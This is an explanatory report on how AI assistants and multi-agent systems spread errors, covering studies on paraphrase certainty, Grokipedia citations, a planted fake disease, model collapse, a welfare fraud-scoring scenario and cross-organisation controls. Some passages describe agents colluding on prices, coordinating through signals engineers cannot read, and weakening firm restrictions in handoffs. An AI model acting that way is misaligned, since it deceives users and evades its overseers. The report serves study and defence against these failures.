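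In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge which version sounded more certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 made medical sentences more certain in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase.

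Larger models only partly reduced the problem. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the level of certainty in 32% of cases, compared with 50% for Haiku. An instruction to preserve certainty made increases about as common as decreases, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. These judgements are somewhat subjective, and human raters often disagreed with one another, although the judging model matched their average view better than a typical rater did.

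In both studies, cautious claims tended to sound more confident after rewriting, but the findings on emphatic texts seem to differ. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that emphatic texts became milder over 100 steps while cautious ones became more assertive, until both sounded moderately confident. Belem and colleagues found that some models often strengthened claims that were already confident. After enough rewriting, an assistant can no longer use the tone of a text to tell a guess from a well-supported fact.

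### Which texts a model prefers

An assistant that finds several pages has to choose among them. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had language models choose between items such as products and academic papers, with one described by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item with the AI-written description. Human judges preferred these items less strongly, so better writing probably does not explain the whole effect.

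*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the results and found that the models preferred AI-written text in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own output. If each model had preferred only its own company's style, errors might have stayed within that company's products. Because the models share the preference, buying an assistant from a different supplier would not remove it.

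Even a modest preference for AI-written pages could matter. If a fifth of the pages on a subject were AI-written, and an assistant were twice as likely to choose each of those as each of the others, they would supply a third of its answers. But choosing a product from its description differs from choosing a source for a fact, and a search engine's ranking determines much of what an assistant sees.

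### How often assistants get the news wrong

Assistants can also introduce errors that are not in their sources. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large test of assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries took part. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

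- 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions.
- 20% had major problems with accuracy, including invented details and outdated information.

Google's Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU (2025). The 45% figure can include accurate answers with misleading attributions, so it is not a rate of false statements. Sourcing problems still matter for copied errors, because a reader who follows the wrong link cannot find out where a claim began.

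Assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test on its own journalism. The EBU and BBC compared that test with the BBC's portion of the new results and found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%.

In the closest comparable test from 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The questions and scoring differed from those of the EBU and BBC, so we cannot tell from comparing the two results whether assistants got better or worse.

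Access to live search may have made assistants more likely to repeat false claims at first. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, regularly asks chatbots about claims it knows to be false. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the questions they answered, the failure rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the overall increase came from answering questions they would previously have refused, and the rest from worse answers.

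### An AI-written encyclopedia as a source

The best-documented cases of AI assistants citing another company's AI-written text involve Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's language model, Grok, copied hundreds of thousands of articles from Wikipedia and added material from elsewhere on the internet.

The journalist Bill Adair founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) describes a Grokipedia entry that merges him with a baseball coach of the same name who died in 2002. According to the entry, one man spent 19 years in minor league baseball and won a Pulitzer Prize. The Indian welfare software that confused a rickshaw puller with a car owner made the same kind of mistake. Adair also found 32 errors in a separate entry about himself, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok".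 Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have invented. He credits Grok, however, with finding obscure information that Wikipedia lacks.

By January 2026, both ChatGPT and Gemini were citing Grokipedia, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026). This entry in the organisation's incident database is an AI-generated summary of a news article, so it adds no independent evidence.

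Digibangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses* reports that *The Guardian* tested ChatGPT and found that it cited Grokipedia mainly on obscure subjects, and not on HIV/AIDS or the attack on the US Capitol. ChatGPT also repeated claims about the historian Richard Evans that *The Guardian* had already refuted. Anthropic's Claude cited Grokipedia in a similar way. OpenAI responded that it aims to draw on a variety of public sources and viewpoints.

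This pattern may reflect how many other sources cover each topic. Many reliable pages cover HIV/AIDS, but Grokipedia may have one of the few detailed pages on a minor historical figure. An assistant is more likely to encounter an error on such a page, and less likely to find a source that contradicts it.

Correcting the original page can also be difficult. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that readers' suggested corrections were piling up without a decision. None of Grokipedia's six million articles changed between 24 April and early August, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. Adair writes that updates resumed in late September. For about five months, people could request corrections to false statements about themselves but not get them, while other companies'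 assistants could still cite the pages.

Even before the halt, Grokipedia relied heavily on Grok to check its own work. Two automated accounts, grok and Grok Editor, had submitted 57.8% of all edit requests in the researchers' data, according to PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24 leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck*. An AI system also reviewed the requests. A model that misread a source when writing an article may well misread it again when checking the article.

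### Following one false claim

No one seems to have published a case in which an accidental error was traced from one company's AI system to a second company's and then to a third's. Each known case shows only part of that path. For example, Grokipedia's original article on Renée DiResta falsely claimed that her team at Stanford University had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 US election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta traces the claim to an online commentator and to the "Twitter Files", a series of reports on Twitter's internal documents. So people had spread the claim before an AI system copied it.

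The case of an invented disease called bixonimania comes closer to completing the loop, although researchers planted it on purpose. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether language models would filter out false medical information.

In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers that have not been peer reviewed) about bixonimania, an eyelid condition that computer screens supposedly cause. In the preprints, the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one it stated that the whole paper was made up. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether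 their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers responded to questions that described symptoms without naming the disease.

Three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. In an interview transcribed by FindTube, Osmanovic Thunström said that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made language models treat the condition as more real. If so, the claim returned to the assistants with more authority after passing from the preprints to a journal.

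Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT probably all took the invention from the same posts and preprints rather than from one another, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The *Cureus* article cited the preprints, but there is no evidence that an AI assistant suggested them. The claim that the article then influenced the assistants' answers is the researcher's interpretation. Comparing their answers from before and after its publication could test this.

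Such chains would be hard to document even if they were common. An assistant's answer usually appears only on one user's screen, another user may get a different answer to the same question, and people who paste an answer into a document often don't mention the assistant.

People who deliberately seed propaganda use the same route, but they can publish more copies whenever a search engine removes some. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports findings by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation. NewsGuard found that Copilot had cited a fake news site for a false claim about a petition in Taiwan. The site belonged to a network of 13 such sites, reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

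### When new models learn from AI-written text

An assistant with live search can copy a page soon after it appears. AI-written pages can also affect later models more slowly, by entering their training data. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output. The models first lost rare information and eventually produced repetitive or meaningless text, which the researchers called model collapse.

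Chance is part of the reason that models trained on other models' output lose rare facts. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a fact, and a new model learns from 1,000 documents that the old model generates in the same proportions. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, later generations cannot recover the fact, because they learn only from text that lacks it. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors.

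In one of the experiments, a small language model continued a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, its text had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in the training data, the model's performance fell only slightly.

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that new text on the web adds to the old text and does not replace it. They compared the two situations in linear regression, a statistical method simple enough for them to calculate the error exactly. Let c be the error of the first model, which learns from human data. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after n generations is

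c × n

If the data accumulate, the error is at most

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the error is 10c with replacement and at most 1.55c with accumulation. With accumulation, it stays below 1.65c however many generations follow, because each new batch is a smaller share of all the data. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments with models of text, images and molecules.

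Keeping human text can therefore prevent a general decline, but it does not remove a particular false claim. An archive that keeps every page keeps the guide with the wrong date for the bridge and the pages copied from it. To keep that error out of a new model, a developer would have to recognise which pages are copies, or give more weight to a reliable source such as the town's records.

### Corrections and unread pages

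Assistants can also stop false claims. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots challenged most of the false claims, and the AI summaries above search results challenged a smaller majority.

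Such corrections can change people's minds. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

These results are encouraging for well-known falsehoods, because journalists and fact-checkers have often already examined them. An assistant that searches for the monastery can find their reports. Probably nobody has published a fact-check of the bridge's opening date, so an assistant would have to notice that the guide's date differs from another source's and work out which is right.

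Many AI-written pages may also have too few readers to do much damage. Grokipedia's articles went unchanged for more than three months before this attracted much attention. However, its most popular pages had more than 4.7 million views each, according to figures quoted by Masnick and Moody in *grokipedia*. Assistants cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Ahrefs counted 24.9 million AI citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia.

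But page views are an incomplete measure, because an assistant can read a page once and repeat its contents to many people. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links in ChatGPT's answers. Most of the tourists who received the wrong date for the bridge would never open the guide it came from.

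## Scenario studies: how a fraud score could become a general rating

A scenario study describes how harm could arise in a plausible future, but not how likely that harm is. Each step can be convincing even if the whole sequence is unlikely. If a harm requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of all six is about 26%.

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues published a scenario about public welfare in which a score meant to detect benefit fraud turns into a general rating of a person, without anyone intending it. They call this implicit social scoring. They knew of no multi-agent systems in welfare at the time, and they do not claim that such systems or the resulting harms are inevitable.

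### From one application to a lasting reputation

Public authorities in the scenario use AI agents to check and approve claims for pensions, housing allowances and other benefits. The agents also pay the money, periodically ask for new evidence and investigate fraud. Citizens have their own agents, which apply for them. The study does not follow a particular person, so suppose that a father from a poor district applies for a housing allowance.

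The housing authority's agent estimates the risk that his claim is fraudulent. The law forbids it to use ethnicity, but it can use his postcode, which may act as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnicity. Suppose 10,000 applicants live in his district and 60% of them have an immigrant background, compared with 10% of the 90,000 applicants elsewhere. If the agent flags 20% of applicants from the district and 5% of the rest, it flags 11% of those with an immigrant background and under 6% of everyone else, even though it has no data on applicants' origins.

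The father gets a high score, and the authority shares it. An employment office and a tax office receive the words "high risk" without the data or the model behind them, and their agents treat the label as a fact about him, like his age.

The agents at these offices also make their own assessments of him. They learned from similar data and look for similar warning signs, so they reach similar results. Each agent then treats the others' scores as confirmation of its own.

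The authorities then concentrate their inspections on people with high scores and make the process easier for people with low ones. More inspections uncover more irregularities, which seems to justify the scores. If an authority judges its agents by the money they save, a wrongful refusal counts as a success.

The father now has to send more documents and wait longer. He may move, claim less or tell his agent to share as little as possible, and the authorities' agents may flag any of these changes as suspicious. If many people like him stop claiming, the authorities may conclude that need has fallen and cut the budget. Wealthier people can keep their agents separate from the rest of their personal data, but a family that relies on school grants and subsidised sports clubs cannot easily do so, because each programme creates another official record.

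Eventually, people lose trust. Officials consider the process fair because everyone followed it and the systems' results agree, while claimants consider it arbitrary because nobody can explain the decisions. Some claimants withdraw, and their agents may stop dealing with the authorities. Darius and colleagues expect this to fragment society and weaken democratic accountability.

### How habits could become rules

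A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Darius and colleagues call a norm emergent if it develops through repeated contact, without anyone setting it. Officials might come to distrust applications from a certain street, for example, without being told to. AI agents could acquire a similar habit by copying a successful agent, following a supervising agent's advice or repeating whatever earned a reward.

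Such habits could spread quickly between authorities that share databases and performance measures. Citizens' agents would learn mostly from the agents of relatives, neighbours and online communities, so their habits would spread more slowly and vary between groups. For example, one group might exploit a loophole until the authorities closed it, while another might avoid the authorities altogether.

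Darius and colleagues describe these patterns with Jochen Fromm's typology of emergence. Emergence occurs when the parts of a system together produce something that no part produces alone. In the simplest case, the result does not affect the parts, as when the gears of a clock show the time. In a more complex case, the result feeds back to the parts, as when a rising price leads more people to buy, which raises the price further. Fromm's typology also covers systems with many such feedback loops, some reinforcing and some restraining, whose behaviour is hard to predict in detail. The welfare scenario begins with single loops, such as inspections that justify more inspections, and ends with many. It does not include Fromm's last type, the appearance of something as new as life or culture.

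### How well the evidence supports each step

The past cases in this table involved older software and human officials, not AI agents. Darius and colleagues leave prevention to future research, and the remedies listed here follow from the steps.

| Step | Support | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy raises the score | Past cases, though often without access to the model | Comparing results between groups |
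| The score travels without its context | Past cases and experiments | Legal limits on reuse, expiry of scores |
| Similar systems seem to confirm it | Experiments | Different models and data |
| Scrutiny and resources shift | Past cases and mathematical models | Inspecting some people at random |
| Claimants' reactions look suspicious | Mostly argument | A right to see and correct the score |
| Trust falls | Past cases | Reasons for decisions, effective appeals |
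| Society fragments | Argument only | Public opposition, court rulings |

Experiments have shown that language models make similar mistakes, but the evidence that they form norms comes mainly from games. In an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), copies of one language model repeatedly chose a name for something and tried to match each other's choice. They settled on a shared name without a leader. A minority that used a different name could win over the whole group once it was large enough.

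In that game, any name was as good as any other, so agreement was the only goal. But a fraud score can be wrong, so an agent with access to the evidence has a reason to disagree. The game would be a better guide to welfare if authorities rewarded agreement, and Darius and colleagues expect internal audits to reward consistency with earlier decisions. An authority could weaken this step by rewarding agents for finding mistakes in one another's scores.

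There is little evidence that claimants' reactions would make agents more suspicious of them. Robodebt did count silence against people, but Darius and colleagues offer no experiment in which an agent raised a score because a claimant had become more cautious. Their scenario is also hard to test, because it allows an agent to interpret a drop in claims as either fraud or falling need, and both interpretations harm the claimant.

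There is good evidence that unfair automated decisions damage trust. Besides Robodebt and SyRI, Darius and colleagues cite an Italian algorithm that assigned teachers to schools, which some teachers successfully challenged in court. But these cases also show that distrust can restrain a system, because people who lose trust may protest or sue. They therefore consider organised opposition essential, though they expect authorities to resist it because admitting a fault can mean paying for audits or an entirely new system.

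### Why one remedy may not be enough

A right of correction helps the father only if he knows the score exists and the correction reaches every office that received a copy.

Expiry dates avoid this problem because they work even if he never complains, but copying can defeat them. Suppose a score from January 2027 is valid for one year. If the tax office copies it in December and gives it a new date, it lasts until December 2028. If the housing authority copies it back in November 2028, it lasts until November 2029, and so on. If every copy keeps the original date, they all expire in January 2028. However, correct warnings expire too, so the authorities have to check those people again.

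Legal limits on reuse can stop the tax office from receiving the score but not from calculating a similar one from the same data. Using a different model may help prevent this, but not if both models rely on the father's postcode. Both measures have drawbacks, because authorities sometimes have good reasons to share warnings about fraud or to use the most accurate model available.

No authority could implement all of this alone. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between agents fall outside any single organisation's controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that no single party can implement the measures needed to address compounding failures across agents.

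### The electricity scenario and the full list of risks

The other scenario by Darius and colleagues is set in an electricity network where AI agents control home appliances, trade power and balance supply with demand. A favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy, which raises the price. Others buy because the price is rising, until it collapses. Pricing agents learn to match one another's increases, so customers pay more even though the companies never agreed to raise prices. Agents also develop signals that engineers cannot read and use them to coordinate, until a fault or an attacker disrupts the signals and causes a blackout. Unlike a blackout, unfair welfare scores could go unnoticed for years. The electricity scenario also has closer precedents, such as the Italian blackout of 2003, in which failures spread between the power grid and its communication network.

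From the two scenarios, earlier research and Fromm's typology, Darius and colleagues compiled a list of 17 risks in seven groups.

| Group | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little information, use signals nobody understands or react badly when others change their behaviour |
| Start-up | An early mistake spreads and shapes later decisions |
| Limit | The system gradually settles into a harmful pattern, such as herding |
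| Exit | Distrustful agents leave, and the system may collapse |
| Coalition-building | Agents collude, form echo chambers or let a small group control the rest |
| Resource management | Agents overuse a shared resource or divide it unfairly |
| Complexification | Separate problems combine into behaviour that is hard to predict or control |

Some of these risks have experimental support. In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, agents built on fifteen language models had to share a resource without exhausting it, and even the best model succeeded less than 54% of the time. The models included GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. The list does not rank the risks by probability or severity. The groups also overlap, so a wrong fraud score that becomes a lasting consensus belongs under both "start-up" and "limit".

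### How experts judge the danger

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, is more cautious. It accepts that errors can spread between agents and that agents built on the same model may fail together, but adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited". It classes them as malfunctions, along with invented legal citations and faulty code, whereas Darius and colleagues see a risk to society. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI and, unlike the previous edition, does not cover bias and privacy, so the fact that it does not discuss welfare scores is not evidence against the scenario.

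In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the five years to 2030. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks, a category that covers conflict and collusion as well as cascading failures. Over three rounds, participants could revise their answers after reading the others' anonymous ratings and reasons, so their final answers were not fully independent.

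The experts did not consider multi-agent risks among the five most severe. Assuming that governments and companies take practical and affordable precautions, the average estimated probability of a catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five, which did not include multi-agent risks.

These estimates are a poor guide to the welfare scenario. In the survey, a catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. Unfair welfare scores would more likely lead to widespread discrimination, which is only in the middle of the survey's five-level scale. Saeri and colleagues also caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI.

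### Old problems in a new form

One objection to the scenario is that little in it is new. Government offices passed on labels without giving the reasons for them long before they had computers, and an official's poor opinion of a family could carry over from one file to the next. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists "shared blind spots and repeated mistakes" among the failures of multi-agent systems, but groups of officials have these too.

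Software engineers also recognise the pattern. In 2006, Jeffrey Mogul wrote about emergent misbehaviour in complex software. John Rushby has described how safe components can form an unsafe system, either because they interact in ways nobody expected or because something unexpected passes along a known connection.

The welfare cases support this objection. Officials and simple software were enough to produce Robodebt, and lawsuits under existing law helped end both Robodebt and SyRI. If agents only repeat these failures, authorities already know the main remedies, such as giving reasons, hearing appeals and deleting old records, and do not need a theory of norms among agents.

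Bengio and colleagues are less certain that the old lessons still apply. They cite earlier research on the reliability of conventional software agents, but consider it unclear how much of it holds for agents built on language models. Agents would work faster than officials and handle more files, but they may also be easier to correct, since an authority can change the instructions of all its agents at once but cannot change its staff's habits that way.

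To help settle the question, researchers could give the same claims to two groups of agents and let only one group see its members' scores. If both groups were equally harsh on poor districts, the cause would probably be the data or the model, as in older systems. If the agents that saw one another's scores became harsher, and stayed harsher after the researchers deleted the wrong score that started the change, that would be evidence of an emergent norm.

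## What organisations can do about errors that cross their boundaries

When the benefits agency discovers that the March payment was holiday pay, it can correct its own file and change its own agent, but it cannot edit the housing register. Reid and colleagues therefore ask who can apply each control. An organisation can configure its own agents, while several organisations can make binding agreements with one another or build rules into shared infrastructure, such as a message system that rejects incomplete records.

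An organisation may be able to catch an error but have too little incentive to do so. The benefits agency would pay for a more careful check of each label, but the claimant and the housing agency would gain most from it. The benefits agency may therefore not do the check unless an agreement requires it.

### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues examine four governance practices that become harder when agents interact.

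Attribution means establishing which agent caused an outcome and for whom it acted. It can fail because the records are incomplete, or because nobody can identify the decisive step even in a complete record. In the payslip case the decisive step was the misreading, but sometimes there isn't one, as when three lawful deductions together leave the woman unable to pay her rent.

Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal. The benefits agent may have permission to share a marker so that others can check benefit claims, but this does not entitle the housing agent to use it to move an application out of the fast queue.

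Oversight means that people can follow what agents do and step in. Agents can produce more decisions than reviewers can read, and a reviewer who faces constant approval requests may start approving them by reflex. Reid and colleagues suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Even with unlimited time, a housing officer who sees only the rating "high risk", and not the information behind it, would miss an error in that information.

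Evaluation means showing that a system is fit for its purpose. The housing agent could pass all its own tests, because it copies labels exactly as its designers intended.

Errors are harder to attribute once they cross from one organisation to another. Suppose the benefits agency's log shows that it sent marker B-207, and the housing agency's log shows that application 5513 left the fast queue because of a risk flag. If nothing connects the two numbers, an investigator cannot prove that one event led to the other. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. To repair it, the agencies need an identifier that stays with the label when it is passed on, a common way to verify whose agent sent it, and a digital signature from each agency on its own part of the log. A signature shows who vouched for an entry and whether it was changed later, but not whether it was correct in the first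 place.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the job of keeping such records coherent to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Two agencies that only exchange files may have no such operator, so their agreement would have to name one.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built a system of this kind for a simulated federation of eight organisations. It verifies each agent's identity, checks that the agent runs an approved model with approved tools and instructions, and keeps a signed log. In tests with two of the organisations, the share of attacks contained rose from 43% to 84%, and the checks added about 174 microseconds per request. That figure excludes the staff and negotiations that eight real organisations would need. The misread payslip would still pass every check, because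 the benefits agent is genuine and runs its approved configuration.

Detailed logs are also a security risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it valuable to attackers. Agencies can encrypt sensitive fields, restrict access and delete old entries, but they can't use deleted entries to trace errors discovered later.

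### One label, before and after

The simplest improvement is to the label. In a structured handoff, the sender fills in a fixed set of fields, and software can reject incomplete records. The table shows what the benefits agency sends to the housing agency in the invented case, and what it could send instead.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | High risk | March income may exceed the amount declared |
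| Meaning | – | Possible overpayment of benefit; no bearing on rent or crime |
| Type | – | Inference by an AI agent |
| Evidence | – | One payroll entry; nature of payment unknown |
| Origin | Benefits agency | Benefits agency, record B-207 |
| Checks | – | None; employer not yet contacted |
| Valid | – | 2 April to 2 May |
| Permitted use | – | Ask for more information; do not delay or refuse a service |
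| Recipients | – | Housing agency, 3 April |

The housing agency's entry would keep the number B-207 and the original dates, and list its type as "copy". The police agent would then see that the two entries have the same origin and could report them as a single unverified inference. A supervisor at the benefits agency who saw "None" under "Checks" might decide not to send the label.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the value of a required field with a company's travel agent. A contractor asks for a flight to Sydney. In a free-text handoff, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the handoff uses a form instead, the empty departure airport field makes the agent stop and ask.

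Required fields help mainly with missing information, because an agent can still enter the wrong figure in an income field. *AgentAsk* (2025) sorted handoff errors in an annotated set of 824 cases and attributed 29% to missing data, 37% to corrupted content, 27% to ambiguous references and 7% to agents unsuited to their role.

The best practical evidence for structured handoffs comes from hospitals. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes I-PASS, a standard format that doctors use to hand over patients at a change of shift. After several paediatric training programmes introduced it, medical errors and preventable harm fell significantly. However, these doctors shared a profession and a vocabulary, unlike a benefits office and a police force.

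The agencies also have to agree on what the words in a form mean, and keep to those definitions as each agency changes its rules. Agents may also weaken a clear instruction as they pass it on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that agents could weaken firm restrictions when they shortened a handoff, even if they kept the format. "Do not delay a service" could become "delay with caution". Software could prevent this by copying the permitted use directly from the original record, so that no language model rewrites it.

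### What provenance adds

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what has happened to it since. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether provenance stops claims from changing as agents pass them on. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted and sent each one through a chain of five agents, each summarising it for the next. Some chains passed on plain text, while others attached each claim's source, evidence and history, and a note on whether anything supported it.

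| Claims with the same meaning after five agents | Text only | With provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at every step | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

The chains with provenance also used a fixed format with a separate field for the claim, which may explain part of the improvement. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, so larger ones might have done better without help. One of them, Mistral 7B, returned the full provenance record in only 65% of cases.

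The framework does not verify claims. In the provenance chains, about 96% of the unsupported claims arrived intact. A false "high risk" label would presumably arrive intact too, but the recipient would know that nobody had confirmed it.

Even a label that cites evidence can be wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes between a claim that has a citation, a claim whose source is relevant and a claim whose source supports it. The benefits agent could cite a real and relevant payslip for its wrong conclusion. Someone still has to check the conclusion against the payslip, but they can use the citation to find the right one.

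Provenance is most useful for recognising copies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which agents approved payments. The best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% of correct payments, while an equally safe rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9%.

The fuller record conflicts with privacy, because it tells the housing agency about the woman's wages. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a claim, for example that it has enough money, without revealing its account balance. The benefits agency could similarly certify that its label rests on one unverified document without disclosing the document. But then the housing agency couldn't check the inference itself. It could ask the woman, who has the payslip and the strongest reason to produce it, but this puts the burden of proof on her.

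### How much do extra checks help?

Suppose the benefits agency produces 1,000 false labels, and each passes through three checks that catch 80% of errors. In general, if each of k checks catches an error with probability q, the share that slips through is

(1 − q)ᵏ

Here that is 0.2³, or 0.008, so eight false labels would survive. This is correct only if the checks fail independently.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 false labels come from misread lump sums, which none of the three checks can recognise. Each check catches eight in nine of the other errors, so its overall rate is still 80%. After three checks, about one of the other 900 false labels remains, along with all 100 lump sums, for a total of about 101. A manager who measured each check separately would have predicted eight. Three more checks of the same kind would remove only about one more false label.

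*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of errors that slip through k checks. It is the average of αᵏ over all errors, where α is the probability that a check misses a particular error. In the example, α is 1/9 for 90% of the errors and 1 for the other 10%, which extra checks cannot catch.

A check that uses new information can expose the remaining errors. If an officer asks employers about the 101 surviving labels and this exposes 80% of them, lump sums included, about 20 are left. The housing agency could require such a check before it acts on a label. Ideally, the benefits agency would carry it out, because a correction at the source can reach every organisation that receives the label.

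Shared blind spots are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item. The nine judgements were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites the same problem in work from the 1980s by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written separately for the same task tended to fail on the same inputs.

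Using a different model for checking may help, even if it is weaker, because the checker needs to catch this sender's errors rather than errors in general. Suppose a strong model catches 90% of errors in general but only 30% of those made by the sender, a closely related model, while a weaker, unrelated model catches 60% of the sender's errors. The weaker model is the better checker here, unless it also raises many false alarms. To measure how many of the sender's errors each model catches, the agency needs a sample of known ones. Mixing models doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, since the agents that searched for the imaginary contact list in the AI Village came from several companies.

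Giving the same model a different job can also help. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EnviSmart, a system that Florida International University uses to publish environmental data. At each handoff, the sending agent packages its work with a record of its provenance, and software or another agent checks it. Work that fails the check goes no further. Agents can prepare data without having permission to publish it.

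In one project, an agent used the wrong coordinate fields for 2,452 monitoring stations. The files had a valid format, but the stations appeared in impossible clusters. A check blocked publication, and the system produced a verified correction after 80 minutes. Across the project, the agents that produced the data missed four errors in their own work, and auditing agents built on the same model caught all four. This count excludes any errors that both groups of agents missed, so it doesn't show that the auditors caught every error.

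EnviSmart is a rare example from real use, but one university controlled all of its agents. EnviSmart could also check a station's location with a simple rule about latitude. Few rules that simple exist for checking information about people's lives, though a benefits agency could hold back any label based on a single month's income.

Checks take time and also block some correct claims. If each of three checks wrongly blocks 5% of correct labels, together they block about 14%. *JuryProbe* (2026) explores one way to limit this, which is to check against sources only where agreement among models is least trustworthy. The claim-tracking layer of Xie and colleagues kept a planted error out of 89% of results in its least resource-intensive mode, but it read every message, which neither agency could do alone.

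### Recalling a label

Some errors will get through, so organisations need a way to withdraw them. To recall a wrong label, the sender must know who received it, and each recipient must know whom it passed the label to. If each organisation records 90% of the labels it sends on, a recall has only about a 73% chance of following a label through three handoffs (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

The agencies could avoid keeping copies. The housing agency would store only the number B-207 and ask the benefits agency for the current status before each decision, so a correction would take effect at once. But the benefits agency would then learn whenever the woman applied for a flat, and a fault in its system could halt housing decisions. Expiry dates work without a connection between the agencies, provided that copies keep the original date, but a wrong label can cause harm before it expires.

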